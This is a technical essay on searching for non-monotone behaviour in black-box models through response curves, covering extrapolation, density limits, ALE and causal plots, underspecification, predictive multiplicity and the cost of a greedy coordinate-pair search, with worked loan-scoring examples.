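Hooker and Mentch show how the erratic behaviour arises by simulating 200 points with two features, correlated at 0.9, and an outcome that depends only on the first. The points lay along a diagonal, so the two corners where one feature is high and the other low were empty. A random forest trained on the points reproduced the true pattern along the diagonal, but in the empty corners its predictions also depended on the irrelevant second feature. Each tree in a forest divides the space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of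 the training points in each box. Every box must contain training points, so one that covers an empty corner also includes points from one end of the diagonal or the other. Because the forest averages its trees, its prediction in the corner mixes outcomes from two distant groups of points.

Across 100 neural networks trained on such data, predictions varied much more away from the diagonal than along it, so the shape of a curve in those regions depended largely on chance. Linear models did not have this problem because their slope is the same everywhere. The problem occurs only when a flexible model is combined with correlated features, which Hooker and Mentch call a very common combination.

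Partial dependence plots can be inaccurate even when the model predicts well. In a similar simulation, Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, fitted neural networks to 50 generated data sets. The networks explained about 97 per cent of the variance in cross-validation, close to the most that the noise allowed. Yet many of their partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful, because the averages included predictions from regions without data.

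These critics are mostly concerned with whether a plot describes the real relationship between a feature and the outcome. Someone auditing a model wants to know what the model does, and a response curve shows that exactly, even where there is no data. The critique still affects how to read a high-utility curve, because a large swing far from the data may only show how a random forest predicts where it has no training data. A bank that rejects the model because of that swing may be reacting to applicants who will never exist.

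### Feature ranges and a density threshold

To keep curves realistic, Inouye and colleagues limit how far each one may run. They record the lowest and highest value of every feature in the training data, as vectors $m$ and $M$. They also fit a density model $\hat p$, which gives a low value to unusual combinations of features. Their 2019 draft defines the admissible distances $s$ along a direction as

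$$S_v = \{\, s : m \le x_0 + sv \le M,\;\; \hat p(x_0 + sv) \ge \min_i \hat p(x_i) \,\} \cup \{0\},$$

and runs the curve from $a = \min S_v$ to $b = \max S_v$. The threshold is the density of the least typical training point. Adding zero to the set keeps the data point itself on the curve, even if it comes from new data and falls outside the limits.

Because $a$ and $b$ are the outermost admissible distances, the curve can include inadmissible distances between them. If the admissible distances run from −2 to 1 and from 6 to 8, the curve runs from −2 to 8, and half of it lies between 1 and 6, which the threshold was supposed to exclude. The utility includes that stretch, so the highest-scoring curve may get its entire score from inputs that fail the test.

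The draft does not specify a density model. A simple option is a Gaussian, the multivariate bell curve. The points above any given density then form a solid ellipsoid, and a straight line crosses an ellipsoid in a single segment, so $S_v$ has no gaps. The data can still have one, however. If a bank lends small sums to students and large sums to homeowners, a Gaussian peaks near the middle, where there are few customers.

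With a Gaussian, the density condition is equivalent to

$$(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) \;\le\; \max_i\, (x_i-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x_i-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The square root of the left side measures distance from the centre in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. Among 1,000 applicants whose seven features really are Gaussian, the farthest will typically be about five standard deviations out. If income has a correlation of 0.95 with one other feature and none with the rest, an average applicant's income can then move by about 1.6 standard deviations on its own. The feature ranges alone would allow a little over three. The density condition does restrict the search, but one badly mistyped record can loosen both limits for everyone, since each depends on the most extreme training points.

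Hooker and Mentch use a stricter rule for individual curves. They draw a curve as a solid line only where the feature is within two standard deviations of its usual value given the other features, which in this example would be about 0.6 of income's overall standard deviation either way. The rule requires an estimate of how each feature varies given all the others, which is hard to get when there are many features. They also warn against averaging only the solid parts, because the average would attribute one feature's effect to another. A search that scores each curve separately avoids this problem.

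In recent work on feature importance, Borgonovo and colleagues replace each feature's values with the values at the same ranks in a normal distribution, make their changes on that scale and convert back. In an example with two uniformly distributed features with a correlation of 0.95, their new points stayed among the original ones, while a method without the conversion put some points outside the possible range. They prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the data if the converted features are jointly Gaussian. Using the same conversion before fitting $\hat p$ would suit skewed data such as incomes, which have a long upper tail, better than a plain Gaussian does.

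How realistic the inputs need to be depends on who sets them. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise clinical researchers to keep their interpretation within the bounds of the observed data. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) instead treats all inputs as independent, describing this as reasonable when exploring designs. An engineer choosing a beam's thickness and length can build any combination, including ones nobody has tried.

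### Small steps instead of long curves

Apley proposed to avoid empty regions by never moving a data point far. His accumulated local effects plot, or ALE plot, divides the range of a feature into intervals with end points $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$. Each data point moves only across its own interval, and the plot adds up the average changes:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i\,:\,x_{i,j} \in (z_{k-1},\,z_k]} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big].$$

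Here $n_k$ is the number of data points in interval $k$, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. The full version also shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. An applicant who earns 2,100 might contribute only the change in score between incomes of 2,000 and 2,500, while applicants who earn more contribute the changes over higher intervals. In Apley's simulations, these plots stayed close to the true effects when the partial dependence plots did not.

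But the method doesn't solve the problem for a search. An ALE plot joins steps taken by different people, so it doesn't show any single applicant's response, and a fault that affects one applicant disappears in the averages. Researchers also disagree about whether the method ends extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues note that its small steps keep the inputs near the data, but still count it among the methods that suffer from extrapolation. Choosing a measure of importance is no easier. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that when features are highly correlated, measures that ignore the correlation often disagree drastically with measures that respect it, and that both kinds have serious flaws.

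### Letting the other features respond

Another way to avoid impossible inputs is to update the other features whenever one changes. This is easy if a formula connects them. *Dark Quest II* (2026), a paper on a neural network that replaces slow simulations of how matter clusters in the universe, varies one cosmological parameter at a time to see where the network's errors grow. When the network also receives a spectrum calculated from those parameters, the paper recalculates the spectrum for each new value. A lender could likewise recalculate the monthly instalment whenever the search changes the amount or duration of a loan.

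Most features have no exact formula between them, only cause and effect. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, ask the user to supply a causal model of the features, which states how each responds to the others. For every person and every value of the chosen feature, a program works out what that person's other features would become and then queries the black box. If the responses are exact functions $g_1, \dots, g_d$ of the chosen feature's value $s$, the curve is

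$$r(s) = f\big(g_1(s), \dots, s, \dots, g_d(s)\big).$$

Their main example has three quantities: parental income $P$, school funding $F$ and graduates' starting salary $S$. Apart from noise, $F = 2P^3$ and $S = F - P^2$. Raising $P$ from 0.5 to 1 with funding fixed lowers the salary by 0.75. If funding responds, it rises by 1.75 and the salary rises by 1. A model that had learned these equations perfectly would therefore give a falling or rising curve, depending on whether the analyst held funding fixed or let it respond.

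The reversal also occurs in real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of others. When they increased the level of a protein called PKA, the prediction fell if the other inputs were held fixed but rose if those inputs responded to the change. An ALE plot also showed a fall, so staying near the data was not enough to capture the causal effect.

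They prove that individual conditional expectation curves are a special case of their plots, in which every feature affected by the change returns to its original value. Such a curve shows only the direct dependence of the model's output on the chosen feature, which is sometimes what a checker wants. For example, a lender who asks whether the income field by itself can lower a score should hold everything else fixed, even if the resulting applicant is unusual.

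Checking only for direct dependence on race can miss racial bias, as when a model uses postcode in place of race. Loftus and colleagues allow the chosen feature to be one that the black box doesn't use, provided the causal model connects it to features the black box does use. A checker could then vary race, update postcode and schooling according to the causal model, and see whether the score changes.

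The drawback is that someone has to supply the causal model. Loftus and colleagues show that different causal models can produce different plots for the same black box, and that a wrong one can mislead. They suggest plotting the range of curves from several candidate causal models when the causes are uncertain. Inouye and colleagues defined their 2019 utility measures for any continuous curve, so a search could in principle score causal curves too. Such a search would tend to find errors in the causal model as well as faults in the black box, just as an unrestricted search finds impossible inputs.

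### When unrealistic inputs are worth searching

Inouye and colleagues treat the density threshold as optional. They argue that searching away from the training data helps to detect unwanted bias and to check how a model performs on rare, confusing or adversarial inputs, especially in self-driving cars. For example, a density model fitted to upright signs would probably have ruled out the upside-down stop sign, even though a real sign can come loose and turn on its post.

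A density threshold can't distinguish impossible inputs from possible ones that haven't been seen. A retired child and a 25-year-old with a large inheritance may have equally low density in a bank's records, but only the 25-year-old could apply for a loan. If the checker knows a firm rule, such as that nobody has worked for longer than they have been alive, it is safer to exclude inputs that break the rule and keep other rare combinations in the search. Keeping them matters most when people can choose their own inputs, because a fraudster who discovers that an odd combination of answers produces a high score will submit it, even if few honest applicants give similar answers.

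A checker can also run the search with and without the threshold. Removing the threshold lengthens the curves, so the two utilities aren't directly comparable. If the utility is an average along the curve, a fault near the data point counts for less on a longer curve, and the search without the threshold may even give the lower utility. Scoring both winning curves over the same stretch makes the comparison fair.

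## Joint optimisation over the direction and the data point

Once a checker has chosen a utility measure and a set of allowed directions, finding the model's strangest behaviour becomes an optimisation problem. The simpler version fixes the data point. A loan officer reviewing one decision starts from that applicant, $x_0$, and looks for the direction with the highest utility:

$$v^*(x_0) = \arg\max_{v \in V} U(x_0, v),$$

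where $V$ is the set of sparse directions, which change at most $k$ features. Inouye and colleagues solved this version when they found the curve in duration, age and credit history for a single loan applicant.

A bank that is deciding whether to use a model at all has no particular applicant in mind. It can leave the data point open too, and search a dataset $D$ of real applications:

$$(x_0^*, v^*) = \arg\max_{x_0 \in D,\; v \in V} U(x_0, v).$$

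This is the joint search, and it amounts to one search inside another:

$$\max_{x_0 \in D} u(x_0), \qquad u(x_0) = \max_{v \in V} U(x_0, v).$$

The inner search finds the worst change for each applicant and records that change's score, $u(x_0)$. The outer search picks the applicant with the highest score. Both steps maximise, so trying every combination would give the same answer in either order. In practice, there are too many combinations to try when two or three features may change together, so an optimiser has to choose which directions to test.

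The search returns a real application, a change to it, the response curve and the utility. The bank can look up the applicant's file, see which features changed, and use the curve to find where the score drops and by how much. Restricting $x_0$ to $D$ guarantees only that the starting point is a real case, so other points on the curve may still correspond to impossible inputs.

### A worked example with two features

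Take a model with two features, each between 0 and 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2\,x_1^2.$$

The dataset contains three points, $(0,0)$, $(0,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$. The checker is looking for reversals, so the utility is the mean squared distance from the nearest curve that never falls. Also accepting curves that never rise would give the same scores here. The table shows the model's output at five evenly spaced positions along each curve, from start to end.

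| Curve | Start | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | End | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ rises, $x_2 = 0$ | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ rises, $x_2 = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.219 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.500 | 0 |
| $x_1$ rises, $x_2 = 1$ | 0 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.0070 |
| Average of these three | 0 | 0.219 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Both rise from $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0.234 | 0.375 | 0.328 | 0 | 0.0167 |

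The average curve rises throughout, so a partial dependence plot for $x_1$ would show no problem. The curve at the most typical data point, $(0,0.5)$, is identical to the average, so checking that point wouldn't reveal a problem either.

At $x_2 = 1$ the output rises to 0.25 and falls back to 0. The best rising fit keeps the first value and replaces the other four with their mean, 0.156. The model's outputs differ from this fit by 0, 0.031, 0.094, 0.031 and −0.156, with a mean square of 0.0070.

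The diagonal from $(0,0)$ runs in the direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$. When both features equal $s$, the output is $s - s^3$, which again rises and returns to 0. The best fit is 0 followed by four values of 0.234. The output differs from this fit by 0, 0, 0.141, 0.094 and −0.234. The mean square of these differences is 0.0167, more than twice the score of the worst single-feature curve.

The inner search gives each data point its own worst direction:

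| Data point | Highest utility, one feature | Highest utility, up to two features | Where that curve ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0.0167 | $(1,1)$ |
| $(0,0.5)$ | 0 | 0.0112 | $(1,1)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | 0.0070 | 0.0070 | $(1,1)$ |

The joint search returns $(0,1)$ if only one feature may change and $(0,0)$ if two may change. Both single-feature curves have a utility of zero at $(0,0)$, so a checker who first screened the data points one feature at a time, and then tried combinations only on the suspicious ones, would discard the worst case at the first step.

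The coarse grid inflates these scores because it gives a fifth of the weight to the end of the curve, where the output has fallen furthest. On a very fine grid the two scores drop to 0.0035 and 0.0069. The diagonal still scores higher, but utilities are comparable only between curves sampled in the same way.

### When an average can and cannot show a reversal

The average curve can never look worse than the worst individual curve, provided that "acceptable" means never falling. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the response curves for one feature over a common range, and let $\bar r$ be their average. Then

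$$U(\bar r) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n U(r_i) \;\le\; \max_i U(r_i).$$

This holds because the average of the best rising fits to the individual curves also never falls, so it is an acceptable fit to $\bar r$. Its squared distance from $\bar r$ can't exceed the average of the individual squared distances, because averaging lets positive and negative gaps cancel. In the example, the squared distance from $\bar r$ is 0 for the best fit and 0.0023 for the averaged fit, and the average of the individual squared distances is 0.0070.

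The guarantee fails if the checker accepts both curves that only rise and curves that only fall. One applicant's scores might be 0, 0.4 and 0.4, while another's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Their average is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, which rises and then falls, although neither applicant's scores do. An average plot can therefore show a fault that no individual curve has, as well as hide a real one. Scoring the curves separately avoids both mistakes.

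### The German loan models

The 2019 loan comparison by Inouye and colleagues is a joint search with $k = 1$. It favoured only gradient boosting out of five models with similar accuracy. In the published paper they kept three of the models (a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a deep neural network), and the neural network was again far from monotone.

With 100 applications and seven numeric features, a search of this kind scores 700 curves per model. Accuracy, which is near 62 per cent for these models, is an imprecise way to choose between them. On a test set of 250 applications, for example, its standard error is about three percentage points, so a gap of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

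But 62 per cent is low for these data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the same records, lists 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, so a rule that approves everybody is right 70 per cent of the time. Unless the test cases had a different balance of good and bad loans, all the models did worse than that rule. The comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can behave differently, but it doesn't show this for models that a bank would call good.

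Accuracy may also be the wrong measure for this problem. The edition that Inouye and colleagues used, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), comes with a table of costs in which approving a bad loan costs five times as much as refusing a good one. Over the 1,000 loans, approving everybody costs $300 \times 5 = 1{,}500$ and refusing everybody costs 700. A model that is right on 62 per cent makes 380 errors. If $b$ of them are approvals of bad loans, its cost is

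$$5b + (380 - b) = 380 + 4b,$$

which is below 700 whenever $b$ is less than 80. Such a model would be more useful than either blanket rule in spite of its lower accuracy.

The available features also affect how to interpret the result. The data include the instalment as a percentage of disposable income but not income itself, so the search couldn't test the standard example of a score that falls as income rises. They do include age, but a score that rises and then falls with age may be correct.

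Four more of the seven features take only a few values. For example, the number of dependants has two levels in the data, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. A decision tree can only split such a feature once, between the two levels, so its curve has at most one step and is always monotone. A neural network's output changes smoothly between the levels and can rise and fall. A search that samples the whole interval would penalise the network for that reversal, although no application could have the intermediate values. Checking only the values that occur in the data would remove this bias towards trees.

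The loan amounts are a smaller problem. According to the corrected edition, somebody transformed them with an unknown increasing formula before publication. The amounts stay in the same order, so a rising curve still rises. But the formula stretches some parts of the axis and shrinks others, which changes how much weight the utility gives to each part of the curve. If two models have faults at different loan amounts, their ranking could depend on the formula.

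Each search also covers only one trained model, so a single good result for gradient-boosted trees is weak evidence about gradient-boosted trees in general. Even a software update can change the results. In the notes to their code, Inouye and colleagues warn that its figures may differ slightly from the paper's because they moved from scikit-learn 0.19 to 0.23.

### Why equally accurate models behave differently

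Accuracy tests a model only at the recorded inputs, while a response curve also shows its output at other inputs. In the worked example, the model $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ outputs 0 at all three data points, as $f$ does, so no test on those points can distinguish the two. However, $g$ rises steadily along every line on which $x_1$ increases, so its utility is zero throughout, while the utility of $f$ reaches 0.0167.

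*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If the procedure selects models only by that performance, details such as the random numbers used to start training determine which one it returns.

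Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model, $\beta$ is the daily rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the number of days that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early data determine only that difference. The pair $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ gives the same growth rate as $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, 0.2 a day, so both fit the early weeks equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5 per cent with the second.

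In a larger test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier with identical code and data, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. Even on the ordinary images, two copies disagreed about 16 per cent of the time.

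Tabular data have the same difficulty when features overlap. The same researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a group, and each model used a different selection. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British people who had not been in the training data. Performance on people from other backgrounds varied far more, and its rank correlation with the British results was only 0.135. In a loan model, the amount borrowed and the monthly instalment might overlap in a similar way. Models that rely on either one may give recorded applicants similar scores but respond quite differently when a search changes only one of the two.

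Some faults that accuracy misses don't come from underspecification. The medical model that rated asthma patients as low-risk learned a pattern that was in its training records, and any accurate model trained on them would probably learn it too. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Retraining with another seed won't remove a structural failure, but it may remove a fault caused by underspecification or replace it with a different one.

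A theoretical result in the same paper suggests that such faults can be specific to a single trained model. The researchers analysed a simple type of neural network with randomly chosen internal weights. For any one network, they could construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but hardly affected a second network that differed only in its random weights. If loan models behave in a similar way, the worst direction for last year's model is a poor guide to this year's, even if the bank hasn't changed the code, so the bank would have to repeat the search after each retraining.

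The bank also benefits, because if many models are equally accurate, it can choose the one with the fewest reversals and may lose no accuracy. Loan data probably allow many such models, since repayment depends on illness, redundancy and other events that application forms don't record. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports proofs, for specific cases, that noisy data tend to allow many models of about equal accuracy.

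### How much equally good models disagree in practice

Two models that are each right on 62 per cent of applications could in theory disagree on up to 76 per cent of them, because each is wrong on 38 per cent and they might be wrong about entirely different people. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity, and the measurements suggest that its extent varies widely.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found relatively little predictive arbitrariness in data from prisons in Catalonia. They built 78 simple scoring systems of similar accuracy to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison. The systems gave quite different weights to the features, but two randomly chosen systems agreed about a randomly chosen person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the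 people.

They also derived the lowest agreement that is possible. For a large set of models with an average error rate $L$, it is close to

$$1 - 2L(1-L).$$

With 78 models that are wrong 35 per cent of the time, roughly the error rate of the systems they started from, the exact formula gives 54 per cent. The actual agreement was much higher because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their design contributed to this, since they required every model to be monotone and to have similar error rates across groups, which left the models fewer ways to differ. A joint search for reversals would find none in these models, because their scores are linear and so change at a constant rate in any direction.

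Neural networks can disagree more, and how much they disagree depends on the source of randomness in training. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or the random switching-off of units during training. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how differently they behave. A bank that wants to know whether a reversal is typical of its training procedure could train several copies from new starting weights and run the joint search on each.

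Models with similar error can have different response curves, even after averaging over the data. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) used automated software to train up to 22 models on each of 35 datasets, then compared the partial dependence plots of all models whose error was within 5 per cent of the lowest. On the forest fire dataset, 21 of 22 models were within that range. The best model's predicted fire size declined slightly with temperature, while the average prediction of the 21 models rose clearly.

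Cavus and colleagues also drew an uncertainty band around the average and found that it contained only 30 per cent of the best model's curve. They suggest that the best model may be overconfident or out of line with the rest. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the band shows the uncertainty of the average, which shrinks as the number of models grows, and not the spread of the models. With 21 models whose predictions follow a bell curve, a 95 per cent band reaches about 0.43 standard deviations either side of the average, and an ordinary model would fall inside it only about a third of the time. The opposite slopes are better evidence of disagreement.

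### What a single maximum leaves out

The gap between 54 and 91 per cent in the Catalan study illustrates a general weakness of worst cases, which is that they say nothing about how common the behaviour is. Suppose a bank runs the joint search on 100 applicants for two models and treats any utility above 0.005 as a fault:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Applicants above 0.005 | 1 | 60 |
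| Median utility | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

Most banks would presumably prefer model A and look into its one odd case, even though model B has the better maximum. The maximum also depends on one applicant, so a different sample of 100 could reverse the ranking. Using the same applicants for both models at least prevents one from scoring better because its sample was easier.

The inner search computes $u(x_0)$ for each applicant, so the bank can plot all 100 values as a histogram, or report the median, the 90th percentile and the share above a threshold alongside the maximum. This takes no further queries to the model if the search changes one feature at a time. An optimiser that abandons unpromising applicants early would have to finish the search for those applicants to complete the histogram.

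Individual scores could also help the people who use the model. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They propose retraining a model several times and measuring how much the versions' predictions differ for each person, so that a human can look more closely at the cases where they conflict. A high $u(x_0)$ is instead a warning about how a single model behaves when the application changes. A loan officer could use it similarly, for instance by checking the curve before telling that applicant how a longer loan would affect the score.

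Searching for a single maximum also finds only the worst fault. A model might treat young applicants with long loans erratically, with a utility of 0.020, and have an unrelated problem with large loans to older people, with a utility of 0.018. The search returns only the first, so the second remains if the bank fixes the first and stops there.

Listing the ten highest-scoring curves may not solve this, because they may all show the same fault. In the worked example, the best curve from each of the three data points ends at $(1,1)$, where the output falls to zero, so a list of the top three would show the same problem for three applicants.

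It is safer to report the worst curve for each feature or combination of features. In their check for bias, Inouye and colleagues similarly plotted the two most biased features for each of two people. The seven numeric features in the loan data would give seven plots for single features and 21 for pairs, few enough for a person to look through. Some would overlap, because a fault in duration also shows up in every pair that includes duration. A checker can leave out a pair unless its utility is clearly higher than that of either feature alone. The diagonal in the worked example stays on the list under this rule, because its utility is 0.0167, compared with 0.0070 for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$.

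## The search algorithm, its cost and its tests

A checker can compare directions by hand when there are two features and three data points, but a program searching seven numeric features, of which up to three may change together, needs a rule for choosing which directions to score. Inouye and colleagues use a method they call greedy coordinate pairs, which starts from a single feature and improves the direction by adjusting two features at a time.

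### Why the search can't follow a slope

The checker can query the model but can't differentiate it, so it can't compute a gradient directly and take a small step uphill, as most optimisers in machine learning do. It can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, but this is slow. One common method nudges each variable in turn, and *Query-Efficient Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that the work this takes grows in proportion to the number of variables. In this search, each nudge also requires a whole new response curve.

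For tree-based models, the estimate may be useless as well as slow. A tree gives the same output to every input in the same box. If the program samples a curve at 50 points and turns the direction very slightly, all 50 points usually stay in their boxes, so the utility doesn't change and the estimated slope is zero. A slightly larger turn moves one point into another box, so the utility jumps and the estimated slope is enormous.

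The utility can also have several peaks, for instance one for duration with age and another for loan amount alone. An optimiser that only climbs will stop at whichever peak it reaches first. The sparsity limit makes the search harder still, because a blend of two allowed directions may not be allowed. If only one feature may change, for example, duration alone and age alone are both allowed, but a direction that combines them is not.

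### Greedy coordinate pairs, step by step

The basic move is a Givens rotation, which turns a vector within the plane of two of its coordinates. For features $i$ and $j$ and an angle $\theta$, the new entries are

$$v_i' = v_i\cos\theta - v_j\sin\theta, \qquad v_j' = v_i\sin\theta + v_j\cos\theta,$$

and all the other entries stay the same. The vector keeps its length of 1, so the result is always a valid direction. *Efficient coordinate-descent for orthogonal matrices through Givens rotations* (2013) describes such moves as the counterpart, for rotations, of changing one coordinate at a time.

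The algorithm works as follows, with $k$ as the largest number of features that may change:

1. Score every feature alone and start with the best one.
2. For every pair of features, rotate the current direction by each of the angles $0, \pi/M, 2\pi/M, \dots, \pi$. Discard any result that changes more than $k$ features and score the rest.
3. Move to the direction with the highest utility, and repeat step 2 until the direction stops changing.
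4. Try the allowed changes to a categorical feature, such as credit history, and keep the best. If this changes anything, return to step 2.

Suppose the features are duration, age, amount and instalment rate, on a common scale, and duration scores highest alone. The search starts at $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. Rotating duration and age by 36 degrees gives

$$(\cos 36°,\ \sin 36°,\ 0,\ 0) = (0.81,\ 0.59,\ 0,\ 0).$$

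If this has the highest utility of all the rotations, it becomes the new direction. A 36-degree rotation of duration and amount then gives $(0.65, 0.59, 0.48, 0)$, which changes three features. If the limit is three, most rotations that involve the instalment rate are ruled out because they would add a fourth. A 90-degree rotation of amount and instalment rate is allowed because it swaps one feature for the other, giving $(0.65, 0.59, 0, 0.48)$. The list of angles includes 90 degrees only if $M$ is even, so the search can't replace a feature this way when $M$ is odd.

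Step 4 can miss a fault that appears only when the credit history and the loan's duration change together, because the algorithm sets the numeric features before it tries a different credit history.

### Counting the calls to the model

Take the loan data's seven numeric features, with 50 points on each curve, 10 angles, at most three changed features, 10 rounds and 100 applicants. Rotating two features that are both at zero does nothing. Once three features are in use, 15 of the 21 pairs contain at least one of them, so the search needs at most

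$$15 \times 10 \times 50 \times 10 \times 100 = 7.5 \text{ million}$$

calls to the model. Drawing every ICE curve for the same applicants takes $100 \times 7 \times 50 = 35{,}000$. The first step of the greedy search computes exactly those curves, so it adds another 35,000 calls to the total.

The search should need fewer calls than this bound, because a program can check the sparsity limit before it queries the model. When three features are already in use, only about 45 rotations satisfy the limit. If the search adds one feature in each of the first two rounds, it scores about 530 directions per applicant, or about 2.7 million calls in all. That is manageable for a small model on the checker's own computer. With a remote model that takes a tenth of a second per call, the ICE curves would take about an hour, the greedy search about three days, and a search that reached the full bound almost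 nine days.

Inouye and colleagues give the search's complexity as $O(dkMI)$, compared with $O(ndk)$ for all ICE curves, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ the number of angles, $I$ the number of rounds and $n$ the number of data points. They don't define $k$, but the second formula makes sense only if it is the number of points on each curve, not the sparsity limit. With the settings above, both formulas come to 35,000, but the first covers only one data point, and a joint search over 100 applicants takes 100 times as much computation. The first formula also leaves out constant factors. Counting 15 pairs in each round instead of seven roughly doubles the figure and brings the total back to 7.5 million.

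### Testing the optimiser against random directions

To test the algorithm on real data, Inouye and colleagues trained a random forest on the loan applications and drew 10,000 random directions that changed at most three features. In one comparison, the best random direction had a utility of 0.0007, while greedy coordinate pairs found one with a utility of 0.0016. Greedy coordinate pairs also found the direction with the higher utility in every other comparison of this kind.

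Whether 10,000 random directions are a strong baseline for the greedy search depends on how the features are scaled. There are 35 ways to choose three features out of seven. If the features share a common scale and the best direction changes three of them, about 286 of the random directions would change the right three, and about four of those would lie within ten degrees of the best. In raw units, almost no random direction changes the loan amount by much, whereas the greedy search tests a large change in its first step.

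Another test used artificial models whose worst direction was known in advance. The researchers used random polynomials to make each model non-monotone in a chosen direction. They required utility in that direction to exceed a threshold and utility in other directions to be small or almost zero. Greedy coordinate pairs found the correct direction in 100 per cent of cases when one feature could change, 97 per cent with two and 98 per cent with three. The researchers attributed the few failures to examples whose best curve was hard to identify, for instance because it was nearly flat.

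The 100 per cent result is not informative, because with one feature the algorithm tries every feature. The other two results are more impressive, but the construction removed the main danger, a second, lower peak where the search can get stuck. A real model may have many such peaks. The polynomials may also have made the answer easier to find. If a model's output is a polynomial in a weighted sum such as $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$, then changing $x_1$ alone moves along the same polynomial, so $x_1$ is already a partly right direction, and adding some $x_2$ improves it.

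A smaller check has a similar limitation. The researchers ran the search on the function $\sin(2x_0) + \cos(3x_1)$ plus a linear term in the remaining features, and it found the directions of $x_0$ and $x_1$. Each of these features produces a wavy curve by itself, so the first step can find its direction.

### When features matter only together

A harder case for a greedy method is a fault that no single feature reveals. Consider the model

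$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2 + x_3 - x_3^2,$$

with features between 0 and 1 and the data point $(0,0,0)$. The utility is again the mean squared distance from the nearest curve that never falls, measured at five evenly spaced points.

| Features that change | Utility |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone, or $x_2$ alone | 0 |
| $x_3$ alone | 0.0070 |
| $x_3$ with a little $x_1$ (18-degree rotation) | 0.0013 |
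| $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally | 0.0281 |
| All three equally | 0.0633 |

Without the third feature, the search would do well. It would start from $x_1$ or $x_2$ with a utility of zero, and a single 45-degree rotation would raise the utility to 0.0281. A pair rotation adds the second feature and sets the mixture in one move, so it can find a fault that depends on two features if one of them is already in the direction.

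With the third feature present, the search starts from $x_3$, because it has the highest utility of any single feature. Adding $x_1$ or $x_2$ makes the curve rise more steadily and lowers the utility. Swapping $x_3$ for either of them lowers the utility to zero. The search therefore stops at a utility of 0.0070, a quarter of the best utility with two features and a ninth of the utility with all three.

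Running the search once from each feature, instead of only from the best one, solves part of the problem. The run that starts from $x_1$ finds the mixture with $x_2$ and reaches 0.0281. From there, every rotation that brings in $x_3$ disturbs the equal balance between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and lowers the utility. Reaching 0.0633 takes two rotations, and a greedy search rejects the first because it lowers the utility.

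The spacing of the angles also matters. With $M = 10$ the angles are 18 degrees apart, so the closest the search can get to an equal mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 36 or 54 degrees, where the utility is 0.0062, compared with 0.0281 for the equal mixture. Further rounds don't help, because adding or subtracting multiples of 18 degrees only gives other multiples of 18 degrees. A value such as $M = 20$ includes 45 degrees. *Approximating Orthogonal Matrices with Effective Givens Factorization* (2019) describes the general form of the method, which tries every pair but finds the best angle for each with a line search (a one-dimensional search). The checker could run a line search at the end to refine the result.

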